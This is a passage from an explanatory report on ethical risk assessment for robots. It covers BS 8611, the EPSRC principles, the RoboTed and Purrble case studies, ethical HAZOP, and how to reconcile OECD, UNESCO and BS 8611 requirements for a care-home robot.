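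The last column makes the table more useful than a list of concerns, because the team must state there how it will know whether the mitigation worked. The 2016 edition lists six methods: user validation, software verification, expert advice, economic and social assessment, legal assessment, and compliance tests. The committee admitted that both verification and validation are difficult here. Verification means checking that the robot meets its specification, which requires a precise ethical specification that may be hard to obtain. Validation means checking that the robot does what its users need, and the results may differ between users.

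Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) published a simple way to choose between the methods in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*. They applied the 2016 edition to a robot meant to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. They used hardware or software verification for requirements about the robot's functions or appearance, social assessment for outcomes such as the reputation of nurses, and legal assessment for data protection and liability. They chose user validation for questions that only a person's own experience could settle, such as how it feels when a robot moves your leg.

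In its proposal for the revision of BS 8611, BSI warned that the suggested mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario. A team that copies a mitigation from the table still has to check that it works where its robot will operate.

### Remedies in order

BS 8611 takes its order of remedies from machine safety. The design team first tries to design the hazard out, which the 2016 edition calls "inherently ethical design". Where that is not practicable, the team adds safeguards and protective measures. It then gives users information about any remaining risk.

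Replacing the camera with a laser scanner designs out the hazard that the camera poses in the bathroom. A shutter that closes at the threshold is a safeguard, but it can jam. A notice on the bathroom door is information, which helps only people who read it and can act on it.

The last remedy, information, is especially weak in a care home. The committee recognised that some people near a robot will be unable to read a manual, notice a warning light or understand an alarm, and it asked designers to ensure that this creates no additional risk. The notice on the door does not protect a resident with advanced dementia, so the team should treat any hazard it controls only through information as uncontrolled for her.

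### Two tests of acceptability

No remedy removes every risk, so the team needs to know when it may stop. The 2016 edition contains two tests. First, the ethical risks of the identified hazards should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This phrase from British safety law means, roughly, that the team keeps reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Second, the ethical risk of a robot should generally be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action.

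An example with invented numbers shows how the tests work together. A night carer looks in on a resident four times a night and wakes her on one visit in ten, an average of 0.4 wakings a night. The quieter robot wakes her on one visit in forty, but it looks in every 15 minutes for eight hours. That makes 32 visits and an average of 0.8 wakings a night.

The robot is four times better than the carer per visit but twice as bad per night, so it fails if the two are compared per night. That is the better reading of the standard, because its definition of risk includes the frequency of exposure and the resident cares about her night's sleep, although the phrase "the same action" suggests a comparison per visit.

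The team could cut the visits to one an hour, which lowers the average to 0.2 wakings and satisfies the comparison with the carer. But a resident who falls just after a visit might lie on the floor for almost an hour. A pressure mat beside the bed that summons the robot at once would allow fewer visits without that delay. If the mat is cheap and reliable, the first test requires it or something as good, even though the robot already does better than the carer.

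The human comparison also depends on which human the team chooses. A robot that compares well with an exhausted agency nurse may compare badly with an experienced carer who knows every resident. The team should record its choice and the figures it used. Some risks have no close human equivalent. A carer who glimpses a resident undressed will probably forget it, but a robot might store the image, and a fault in its software could affect every home that bought the same model. For life-and-death decisions, the comparison also conflicts with UNESCO's preference that people make them.

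### Learning robots and independent monitors

A robot that learns after delivery may come to behave differently from the one the team assessed. The 2016 edition divides learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. In the care home, the robot might learn where the furniture stands, how to take a corner more smoothly, and that residents accept their tablets more readily if it arrives during a television programme. Strategy learning deserves the closest attention because the robot may have found a way to exploit residents' distraction.

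Two robots that left the factory identical can learn different things and so pose different risks. The committee therefore recommended that designers and operators be able to identify such changes easily in each robot. A requirement for the care home could be that every robot shows on its service screen which learned settings have changed since its last acceptance test. Nielsen and colleagues adopted a stricter measure from the standard, limiting their nursing robot's learning without human supervision.

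Autonomous systems also make decisions, so the committee advised testers to consider why a robot did something as well as what it did. For example, a robot that stops outside a bathroom has behaved well if it recognised the door, but not if its battery ran out there.

Another suggestion was an "ethical verification system" that works independently of the main controller and monitors the ethical outcomes of the robot's actions, much like the runtime monitors that engineers now build. It is modelled on the independent safety systems in aircraft and machine tools, which limit the damage when the main system fails. A designer could run several in parallel, for instance one for privacy and another for environmental effects. Their outputs will sometimes conflict. If a resident falls in the bathroom, a privacy monitor would keep the camera off while a safety monitor would turn it on, so somebody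 has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

### The EPSRC Principles of Robotics

Many of the standard's ethical guidelines go back to a meeting in September 2010. Two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group published five rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprinted them with only minor corrections. In substance, they are:

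1. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
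4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group addressed its rules to people. It rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, partly because those laws treat robots as if they were people who could obey, and partly because no robot could know all the ways a human might come to harm.

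The commentary on the second rule describes a machine, much like the care-home robot, that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. Boden and colleagues accept that this can be useful, but want designers to weigh it against the person's privacy and right to control her own life, including by refusing treatment. They suggest keeping the data only for a limited time and providing off-switches.

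The fourth rule gave the group the most trouble. It describes the impression of intelligence as sometimes desirable and allows it as long as people can find out what the robot really is. The group was worried that a manufacturer might let a lonely owner grow attached to a robot and then claim that it has needs which cost money. The rule therefore allows a care robot to say "good morning", but not to plead for a paid upgrade by claiming to feel neglected. IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* reported that under BS 8611 robots "cannot be capable of deception", which is much broader than the EPSRC rule.

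For the fifth rule, the group considered a public register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence for each robot. It also deleted a phrase that would have let owners and manufacturers build in "self defence" capabilities, so a care robot should not give an electric shock to someone who tries to steal it.

### What the 2023 edition changed

BSI updated the table of hazards (Table 1) and Clauses 5 and 7. In the first edition, Clause 5 contains the ethical guidelines based partly on the EPSRC principles, and Clause 7 covers verification and validation.

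The basic definitions are the same in both editions. The two acceptance tests, the order of remedies and the three classes of learning are documented only for the 2016 edition, but they probably remain in the later one, perhaps under new numbers, because BSI did not single out those parts for revision. The six methods of verification and validation, the ethical verification system and the exact material drawn from the EPSRC are less certain to remain, because BSI revised the clauses they come from. The sample row about a robot's trust in a human may also have changed.

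Even the figure of 20 hazards needs checking against the 2023 edition. Winfield, Swana and colleagues repeat it when discussing that edition, but they are quoting Winfield's earlier article about the 2016 text. BSI publishes a 74-page tracked-changes version of the 2023 edition, which would let a team that used the 2016 edition see which of its assessments to reopen.

### RoboTed, the teddy bear

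*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) gives the clearest worked example of the method, using an imaginary robot teddy bear, a simpler version of the one in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. The bear recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It also acts as a child minder, letting parents watch, listen and speak through it remotely. It has cameras for eyes, crawls on motorised limbs, and converses using a chatbot on remote servers.

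Winfield and Winkle grouped the hazards by type of harm and rated each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely it was.

| Hazard | Level | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trips over the crawling bear | Medium | Make an audible crawling sound |
| The battery overheats | Medium | Use lower-risk consumer rechargeable batteries |
| The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
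| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep language that suggests feelings out of the chatbot |
| The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode, and use the parents' own voices in it |
| Parents rely too much on the child minder | High | Remove the function |
| The bear frightens the child because it is almost lifelike | Low | Try it with children early; use a cartoon voice |
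| Hackers reach the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately after use, with checks that auditors can follow |
| Nobody can find out what caused an accident | High | Build in a secure local data logger |
| Unsustainable materials | Medium | Use sustainable sources and avoid plastics |
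| Faults that nobody can repair | Medium | Make parts replaceable, especially the battery |
| Old bears end up in landfill | Medium | Make parts and materials easy to recycle |

Winfield and Winkle considered the risk that parents would come to depend on the child minder, one of the five functions, so serious that they suggested removing it. This is a simple example of inherently ethical design. Removing the function also eliminates another high risk, that a child would not know whether her parents were listening through the bear.

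Other remedies conflict with each other. The data logger records what the bear did, while the privacy remedy deletes personal data immediately. Winfield and Winkle reduce this conflict by storing the log only inside the bear and keeping only the last few hours. They do not discuss a conflict between two of the psychological remedies. The phrase "RoboTed needs to sleep now" would limit playing time by suggesting that the bear gets tired, and a child who believes that may also believe it gets lonely. "Playtime is over" would end the session without suggesting that the bear has needs. A team should therefore assess each proposed mitigation as if it were a new function.

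In assessing RoboTed, Winfield and Winkle also found five hazards that the 2016 edition of the standard does not list: fear of an almost lifelike robot, weak security, missing data logs, unrepairability and unrecyclability. The omission of weak security is surprising because the standard's table of hazards includes privacy.

### A toy on sale

The inventors of RoboTed, an imaginary bear, could give it any function, so the method also needed a test on a real product. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues extended the RoboTed study to Purrble, a plush animal that helps children to calm down. Purrble vibrates like a racing heart until the child strokes it, then slows and purrs. It has no camera, microphone or network connection. Its "AI" is a counter that, for example, adds a point when someone touches its back and subtracts 20 when someone turns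 it upside down.

Purrble is a simple machine, but the assessors found two physical hazards and seven psychological ones, mostly arising from what it comes to mean in a child's life. They found no privacy or security hazards, and the three environmental hazards matched RoboTed's. Purrble could become a visible sign of mental health problems and attract bullying. It could replace a pet or a conversation that the family ought to have. It could also cause the anxiety it is meant to relieve, if the batteries die or a sibling has taken it when the child needs it. For this last risk, the assessors proposed a battery indicator and limits on how long the child spends with the toy.

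The physical hazards were more mundane. The battery pack lay under a thin layer of fur and could hurt someone if an upset child threw the toy. Children were also likely to share the toy, but its fur was not washable. The remedies were more padding and a removable cover.

The assessors left unresolved the hazard that Purrble might disturb relationships at home, for example in a foster family. They rated this risk from low to high depending on the circumstances, and judged that it needed a separate study. Recording that uncertainty in a risk table is legitimate, and more useful than giving a "medium" rating without evidence.

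Two of the assessors had published the research behind Purrble's design, so the assessment was not independent. However, they knew the toy well, and their list of hazards is unflattering. More importantly, neither toy study tested its remedies, and nobody has shown that a battery indicator makes a child less anxious or that a crawling sound prevents falls.

Winfield and colleagues also say that applying every mitigation might make a toy harder to sell, which they do not see as a bad thing if the product is unethical. They cite My Friend Cayla, a doll that Germany banned on privacy grounds. They leave open whether a company that followed all the advice could earn an adequate return.

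### How much depends on the team

Winfield and Winkle, who carried out the toy assessments, acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee to expose every ethical risk. They call it "a subjective process", and it works only if the team thinks critically and creatively. There are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, they point out, so one team may rate as "high" what another rates as "medium". Culture and individual temperament add to the uncertainty. They advise designers to involve a wide range of users rather than rely on their own judgement, and to have psychologists or social scientists help frame the questions and interpret the answers.

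The German nursing-robot project shows how much the results depend on whom a team asks. In May and June 2021, Nielsen and colleagues held three focus groups with 16 nurses and interviewed eight patients and relatives. At the end of each group, each nurse could name up to three most important concerns. Safety received ten mentions, the effort of using the robot eight, its off-putting appearance five, and personal privacy one. Another four went to the fear that patients would lose abilities they still had, like the resident who no longer walks to the lounge.

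The patients and relatives had far fewer worries about the robot itself, but six of the eight feared that it would affect staffing, for instance by replacing nurses. One hazard that neither group mentioned came from the research literature: a vision system might fail to locate a leg because the patient's skin is dark. This led to a requirement that the robot work equally well for different skin colours, accents, and male and female voices. Members of the project team added the environmental hazards.

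The sample was small, and none of the participants had used the robot. The patients and relatives answered only one open question about negative consequences, which may partly explain why their list was shorter. Even so, a project that asked only the nurses would have given staffing and skin colour little or no attention.

Nielsen and colleagues found BS 8611 helpful because it connected ethical work with engineering. They included the ethical risks in the same risk analysis as the physical ones, and added the remedies to the robot's main list of requirements. They also criticised it for offering little advice on how to carry out each step, including how to involve users. Because the method starts from what could go wrong, it gives teams little help in identifying what a robot should be for, and a team that used only BS 8611 might build a harmless robot that nobody needs.

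For robot swarms, Winfield and colleagues propose assessing risks twice, first in the written requirements and again in the finished design before deployment. Both assessments include stakeholders as well as designers. They also assess the group of robots separately from each machine. A small courier robot may be harmless by itself, but 30 of them could block a hospital entrance. A care home that buys a second and third robot should likewise check what happens when all three queue for the same charger beside a fire door.

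### Searching with guide words

Advice to be imaginative is hard to follow. Safety engineers have an established technique for this problem, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team combines each part of a system with a fixed list of guide words, such as "more" or "late", to prompt questions about how the system could deviate from the plan. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to ethical hazards.

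In an ethical HAZOP, the team looks for harm that could arise where the robot differs from what its user expects. They apply seven guide words (more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never) to each of the robot's functions, alone or combined with its physical design, degree of autonomy or other required qualities. A typical question is "What if the robot did this with less autonomy than the user expects?"

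Menon and colleagues tried the technique at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House with Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. They gave Ari three functions: reminding the user to take medication, offering a video call when the user seems lonely, and suggesting stretching exercises after a long period without movement. The participants were the five authors, three in the house and two online, whose backgrounds included architecture, ethics, robotics and narrative analysis.

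The group recorded 21 findings, but many repeat a hazard in a new setting, so the list contains only about a dozen different hazards. Most were already in the 2023 edition of BS 8611, including lack of informed consent, loss of human autonomy and lack of respect for cultural diversity, but two were new. Under "more", the group identified erosion of confidence, imagining Ari wrongly concluding that the user was lonely until she began to doubt her own feelings. Under "opposite", they identified a lack of associative control, because Ari presents company as a cure for something bad, which might change what socialising means to the user.

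Most participants thought they could have found the first four hazards under "more" without the technique, but would probably have missed the other three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the participants had designed the technique they were judging, and no second group assessed Ari with the BS 8611 table alone or with an ordinary brainstorm. Menon and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and propose comparisons with other methods, including ethical risk assessment.

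The trial also covered only part of the grid. The group ran out of time before fully discussing the medication reminder, and all the published findings come from "more", "less" and "opposite". For a robot that handles medicines, "late" and "never" may be the most important words on the list. Menon and colleagues found that the discussion worked best when participants could move between guide words without finishing one before starting the next. That may well produce better ideas, but it is less thorough than working through a fixed list. A facilitator could allow this free movement and then go back over any combinations the group had missed.

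Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, replaced the guide word "in addition" with "as well as" and added "reverse", which overlaps heavily with "opposite". They also reported two further workshops in Belfast, in which 11 writers used a related technique to criticise short pieces of fiction. Most felt that it helped their creativity. This supports the claim that guide words stimulate ideas, but it is weak evidence that they uncover hazards in robots. A second ethical HAZOP workshop, with school students, would be more informative because its participants did not invent the method, but Menon and Rainer had not finished analysing the results when they published.

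The project's website, Stories and Computing, recommends the technique for public-facing robots. It adds that a team can also apply it to a disembodied AI, which BS 8611 was not written to cover.

The two neglected guide words are quick to apply to the care-home robot. If the tablets arrive late, a resident who trusts the robot may wait an hour without calling anyone, whereas she would have asked a late carer what was going on. If the tablets never arrive because the robot is stuck behind a trolley, she may conclude that the doctor has stopped her prescription. Both cases lead to the same candidate requirement: if a delivery is more than ten minutes late, the robot alerts a carer, and the carer tells the resident.

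## Where the three sources agree and differ

A team that uses the OECD and UNESCO texts to find obligations and BS 8611 to find hazards may have a hundred candidate requirements for one robot. Many are duplicates that the team can merge. Where the texts differ, the amount of work depends on the kind of difference.

A silence is a matter that one text covers and another omits. The team can usually adopt the requirement because nothing in the other text conflicts with it. Two texts differ in strength when they share an aim but one has a looser qualifier or requires less, so a single design can still satisfy both. They contradict each other when one allows a design that the other advises against. Contradictions are rare here, partly because words such as "should" and "as appropriate" leave so much room for interpretation, but they take the most time to settle.

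The BS 8611 column in the table mostly follows the 2016 edition.

| Matter | OECD | UNESCO | BS 8611 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and override | People can override, repair or decommission a harmful system, "as appropriate" | No clause on stopping a running system | The robot can bring its other tasks to a safe state | Silence (UNESCO) |
| Irreversible or life-and-death decisions | Only a general capacity for human oversight | A person makes the final decision | Risk no higher than a human operator's, and as low as reasonably practicable | Contradiction (UNESCO and BS 8611) |
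| Disclosure and deception | People know they are dealing with AI | People can also refuse a human-like or animal-like system and ask for a person | Deception is a hazard | Strength |
| Explanation | A plain explanation "where feasible and useful" | An explanation comes with any decision whose effects are lasting or serious | Testers consider why the robot acted | Strength |
| Privacy | A value to respect | A right that "must be respected" | A hazard to reduce | Strength |
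| Responsibility | AI actors answer according to their roles | People or organisations always answer, never the AI system | Guidelines draw on the EPSRC rule that people are responsible | Very little |
| Environment | One of several good outcomes to pursue | Efficient methods first, and no AI where the damage is disproportionate | A class of hazard | Strength |
| Employment | AI actors respect labour rights; governments deal with job losses | Governments deal with job losses | Designers assess loss of employment as a hazard | Silence (OECD and UNESCO, on designers and job losses) |
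| Whether to build at all | No test | The choice to use AI needs a justification | No direct test, but a robot riskier than a person fails | Silence (OECD) |

### Matters that one text leaves out

None of the 141 paragraphs in UNESCO's Recommendation calls for a way to stop a system while it is running. The closest are paragraph 36, on the human decision to hand over control, and paragraph 127, on refusing a human-like system. A resident can refuse the robot by sending it out of her bedroom, but that does not stop it from rolling towards her neighbour in the corridor. This omission does not give the team permission to leave out a stop function, since UNESCO also wants developers and users to prevent unwanted harms throughout the life cycle. The team can base this requirement on the OECD's override clause.

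The OECD text is the only one of the three that does not address whether to build the robot at all. In its preamble, the OECD Council wants to foster the adoption of trustworthy AI and hopes to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". UNESCO wants to give societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies", and acknowledges that some people do not wish to take part in every technological development. Paragraph 86 of the UNESCO text calls for evidence that an application will have the intended effect, or that its safeguards justify using it. Without either, precaution should prevail. A team that worked only from the OECD principles would not have to compare its robot with a pressure mat. BS 8611 can end a project indirectly, because a robot that remains riskier than a carer fails the human-operator test however useful it is.

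The sources differ on who should deal with job losses. The OECD wants AI actors to respect labour rights and manage risks to them, which would cover a robot that secretly times the carers' breaks. But it leaves job losses to governments, which are supposed to provide training and social protection. UNESCO does the same at greater length, and suggests that states consider new forms of taxation. Under BS 8611, however, loss of employment is one of the hazards that a design team assesses. The team can't run a retraining scheme, but it chooses the robot's tasks and writes the sales material. A requirement could be that the manufacturer's staffing guidance assumes as many carers on the night shift as the home had before it bought the robot.

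### The same aim at different strengths

All three texts discourage robots that pass for people, but they lead to different conclusions in a borderline case. A robot with a face and a warm voice might introduce itself as a robot when a resident moves in. That arguably meets the OECD's duty to make people aware of their interactions with AI. Three weeks later, the resident, who has dementia, mistakes the robot for her sister. The robot then falls short of UNESCO's paragraph 127, under which users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being. Under BS 8611, the team would also assess the distress she may feel when somebody corrects her. The design that best satisfies all three has no human face and repeatedly says in plain words that it is a robot.

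The sources differ on what should happen when a system is too complex to explain. The OECD's phrase "where feasible" allows a less detailed explanation. UNESCO instead warns in paragraph 37 that a lack of transparency limits where people can legally use a system. Under UNESCO's approach, if nobody can explain why the robot's software recommends moving a resident to a secure ward, the home should consider not using the software for that decision. The advice on reasons in BS 8611 is meant for testers, and a test engineer's explanation may not make sense to the resident's family.

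BS 8611 treats privacy as a risk to reduce, while UNESCO's Recommendation treats it as a right, and this difference can change the design. In its entry on BS 8611, the AI Standards Hub (2022), a British information service on AI standards, lists privacy and surveillance first among three areas of concern. Still, a team that treats privacy as a risk may weigh it against cost. If replacing the camera with a laser scanner costs £900 per robot and the team judges the benefit small, it might keep the camera, arguing that the change is not reasonably practicable. UNESCO allows limits on a right only if they have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. If the scanner does the job equally well, the camera is hardly necessary, even if keeping it saves £900. A manufacturer's argument that a reasonable limit takes account of cost would be weak for a machine that enters people's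 bedrooms.

The OECD and UNESCO texts differ widely on the environment, but the difference often matters little for a single product. The OECD mentions natural environments among the good outcomes AI might serve. UNESCO wants states to make AI actors favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources, and it rules out AI where it does disproportionate environmental damage. For the care-home robot, UNESCO's position is a reason to run a small fall detector on the robot itself if it performs as well as a large model in a data centre.

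The three sources agree most closely on responsibility. All of them assign it to people and organisations, so "the robot decided" would not be an acceptable answer to a complaint under any of them. The OECD divides responsibility according to role, context and the state of the art, so the team still has to write down who is responsible for what.

### A robot that is safer than a carer

The sharpest contradiction between the sources concerns a machine that does a dangerous task better than people. Suppose a larger robot helps residents out of bed. Before each lift, it judges whether the resident is steady enough to stand, and a wrong judgement can break her hip. In this example, with invented figures, the robot harms someone in 1 of every 10,000 lifts, and carers working without it harm someone in 4 of every 10,000. Over 100,000 lifts, that is 10 injuries instead of 40.

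The robot easily passes the human-operator test in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*. But the risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable, so if a £300 floor sensor would prevent half of the remaining injuries, the team should fit it. We assume that the team has already taken such measures and that the remaining risk is 1 in 10,000.

In paragraph 26, UNESCO calls for final human determination where a decision's effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse, as a broken hip at the age of 88 often is. The paragraph makes no exception for a machine that outperforms people, so UNESCO advises against a robot that lifts people on its own judgement, while BS 8611 accepts it.

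The team could try to satisfy both by having a carer approve every lift on a handset. Suppose the carer catches half of the robot's bad judgements, reducing those injuries from 1 to 0.5 per 10,000 lifts. But residents now have to wait for an answer, and some will stand up alone instead of waiting. If each minute of waiting adds 1 injury per 10,000 lifts, an average wait of *w* minutes gives a total of 0.5 + *w* injuries.

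| Average wait for approval | Injuries per 10,000 lifts | Compared with the robot alone (1) | Compared with carers (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.75 | Safer | Safer |
| 30 seconds | 1.0 | The same | Safer |
| 2 minutes | 2.5 | More dangerous | Safer |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 | More dangerous | More dangerous |

If carers answer in under 30 seconds, the human check prevents injuries, and both texts support it. If they take between 30 seconds and three and a half minutes, the robot with the check injures fewer people than carers working without a robot, but more than the robot would alone. In that range, a team following BS 8611 would remove the check because it raises the risk, while a team following UNESCO would keep it. If carers take longer than that, using the robot with the check is more dangerous than having no robot.

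These figures favor the check because they assume that carers keep paying attention. Someone who has approved 2,000 sound lifts in a row may approve the next one by reflex. If the check catches nothing, the total becomes 1 + *w*, which is worse than the robot alone at any delay. To be 95% confident in its claim that the robot injures someone in fewer than 4 of 10,000 lifts, the team would also need about 7,500 lifts without an injury.

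Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's text states that "as a rule" people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, which allows exceptions. For example, when a resident steps in front of a moving robot, the robot has to brake at once, without asking a carer first. Paragraph 26 calls for final human determination in both irreversible and life-and-death decisions, and does not include the phrase "as a rule". But UNESCO says in paragraph 140 that readers should understand the text as a whole, so it is reasonable to read paragraph 26 in light of the softer wording in paragraph 36. If the rule allows exceptions where a life is at stake, it should also allow them where the risk is a less serious injury, such as a broken hip.

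UNESCO does not define "final human determination" either, so the team can have a person make the decision earlier. Each morning, a nurse could decide which residents the robot may lift that day. The robot would then choose only when to lift them, and any carer could withdraw the permission. This removes the wait for approval before each lift, keeps a named person responsible, and fits paragraph 36, on handing over control "in limited contexts". However, the nurse can't know in the morning that a resident will feel dizzy in the afternoon. The team could therefore require the robot to refuse to lift, and to call a carer, whenever its reading of the resident's balance differs from the one the nurse saw.

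The exception does not cover medical decisions. In paragraph 123(e), UNESCO says humans should "always" make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist. The nurse or physiotherapist should therefore decide whether a resident with a healing fracture may put weight on her leg, even if the robot, using its sensors, would make better decisions on average.

Apart from injury rates, the case for keeping people in charge is that a carer can hear a resident's objection and answer for the decision afterwards. The opposing case is that requiring approval leaves some residents with broken hips, which is hard to defend to their families on grounds of accountability. The morning decision is the better design here. If it were impossible and approval took two minutes, the team would have good grounds for treating the lift as an exception to UNESCO's rule, provided the team recorded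 the figures and the home agreed.

### Settling a difference

None of the three texts contains a rule for choosing between them. A team can apply binding law first, then the stricter requirement if it can tell which is stricter, and finally UNESCO's proportionality assessment.

Law comes first because the team must follow it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that an EU regulation such as the AI Act binds private companies directly, whereas most international instruments address governments. The paper adds that the Act can also reach companies outside the EU if their systems' results affect people there. A treaty that governments have signed but not ratified, as was the case for the Council of Europe's convention on AI in March 2026, does not yet have this force.

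The law sets a minimum, and the team may have reasons to do more. Under paragraph 120 of UNESCO's Recommendation, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without them. A manufacturer that includes a camera shutter in products sold at home should therefore not omit it from those it exports just because the buyer's law permits it.

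After checking what the law requires, the team looks for the stricter requirement. One requirement is stricter than another if every design that meets it also meets the other. For example, a robot that always stops within one second also stops within two, so the one-second limit is stricter. Similarly, requiring an explanation with every serious decision is stricter than requiring one on request. If a text omits a matter, it rules out no designs, so any requirement on that matter in another text is stricter.

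The rule "take the stricter" gives no answer when neither requirement is stricter. Traceability favours a fuller log, but each added detail that helps an investigator also reduces the residents' privacy. Suppose a family complains that the robot ignored their father when he fell. A log of alarms alone would have no record of the fall, because the robot raised no alarm. Continuous video kept for a year would settle the matter, but it would also record everyone else in the home.

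Energy use can create the same problem. Luccioni and Bengio (2019) note in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* that training an algorithm for longer and on more data, so that it works equally well for every group of people, may increase greenhouse gas emissions. If the robot's fall detector misses too many falls among wheelchair users, fixing it may require more recordings and more training. The stricter fairness requirement then makes the stricter energy requirement harder to meet.

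Here the team turns to paragraph 11 of the Recommendation, where UNESCO calls for assessing the particular case, taking proportionality into account. The team could assess the log in this way.

1. State the aim, which is to find out why the robot missed a fall or raised a false alarm.
2. Confirm that there is a lawful basis for keeping the data.
3. List the alternatives, and drop any that would not achieve the aim. The log that contains only alarms goes at this point.
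4. Among those left, look for the one that intrudes least. The robot could store rough outlines of the shapes its sensors detected, without faces, for 30 days. It could keep software versions and settings for a year, and video only from the 30 seconds before and after an alarm, for 14 days.
5. Ask whether the remaining intrusion is worth it. If families nearly always complain within a month, keeping the outlines for a year would add eleven months of surveillance and very few solved cases.

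UNESCO expects this kind of assessment to involve the people it affects. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 supports this by listing 16 examples of organisations that can help robot developers engage with the public, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*.

Using UNESCO's method as the last step gives one of the three sources an advantage over the others, but the alternatives are worse. The OECD calls its principles complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole, which doesn't help when two of them conflict. The test of reasonable practicability in BS 8611 compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, and is less suited to weighing one resident's privacy against another's safety.

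A more serious objection is that a team can use a proportionality assessment to justify whatever it already wanted to do. The best protection is to record the rejected alternatives and show them to someone with no stake in the product. For example, a resident's daughter may well ask why the team could not delete the outlines after two weeks.

### Shared words in larger collections of guidelines

Guidelines can use the same word to mean different things, and comparing their clauses can miss this. Researchers who have compared much larger collections of guidelines have repeatedly found such differences.

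In the best-known early study, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents. The collection includes the EPSRC rules, which part of BS 8611 draws on, but not BS 8611 itself or the OECD principles, and it predates UNESCO's Recommendation. They found 11 principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47 and sustainability in 14. The United States and Britain together produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

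Jobin and colleagues found that documents sharing the same principles disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom or what it concerned and how to carry it out. For transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, and others called for them to disclose a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Few documents explained what to do when principles conflict. Some called for avoiding harm at all costs and others for balancing risks and benefits, which is close to the disagreement over the robot that lifts people out of bed.

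In 2020, Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes across 36 influential documents and suggested that these might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European Union principles, disputes this, arguing that similar-looking principles can have different meanings and serve different goals.

Later studies used larger samples. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200 documents. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* also analyses 200, published between 2014 and 2022, and reports transparency in 82.5% of them, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%. Sustainability appears in 22%, labour rights in 19.5% and children's rights in 6%. The two studies probably share a collection, since both cover 200 documents, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. The low figures are still useful for design, because a company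 that built its checklist from the most popular principles would probably leave out energy use and jobs, and a toy maker might leave out children's rights.

Golpayegani and colleagues compared fewer but more relevant documents, 13 texts from international bodies including the OECD and UNESCO. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and found 75 concepts, of which only 18 appeared in all six. The team also used software to group related words in all 13 texts. They found that the OECD, the G20 and the United Nations agreed on many topics, while UNESCO and the Council of Europe diverged, partly because they focused more on vulnerable groups. Agreement between the OECD and the G20 is expected, because the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the general pattern as "same terminology, different values". They also found little coverage of the environment.

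A shared term such as "fairness" can leave the design requirement undefined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that neither the OECD principles nor the EU's AI Act specifies a criterion of fairness. For the fall detector, fairness could mean missing the same share of falls among wheelchair users and people who walk, or raising the same share of false alarms for both, and a detector can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

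People who work with AI also interpret these words differently. *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand. Participants tended to describe privacy as something a family or community shares, transparency as a basis for trust and accountability, and fairness as equal access and representation. One described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool knew that it would rain. The interviews show that such differences exist but not how common they are, because the sample is small and the interviewers asked people to define each value "based on your cultural context", which may have encouraged them to stress differences.

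Cultural differences matter in a care home, where residents and their families come from many places. A family that regards privacy as shared may expect a son to see the robot's video of his mother's fall, but the mother may not want him to. UNESCO wants AI policies to take local customs and religious traditions into account, with due regard to "the precedence and universality of human rights". On that basis, the mother decides, and the robot needs a setting that records her choice.

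## Turning requirements into measurable criteria with technical standards and law

The team has merged its candidate requirements and settled the conflicts between them, but many, such as "The robot explains itself to residents", still have no measurable criterion for passing. In paragraph 64 of its Recommendation, UNESCO calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge systems objectively.

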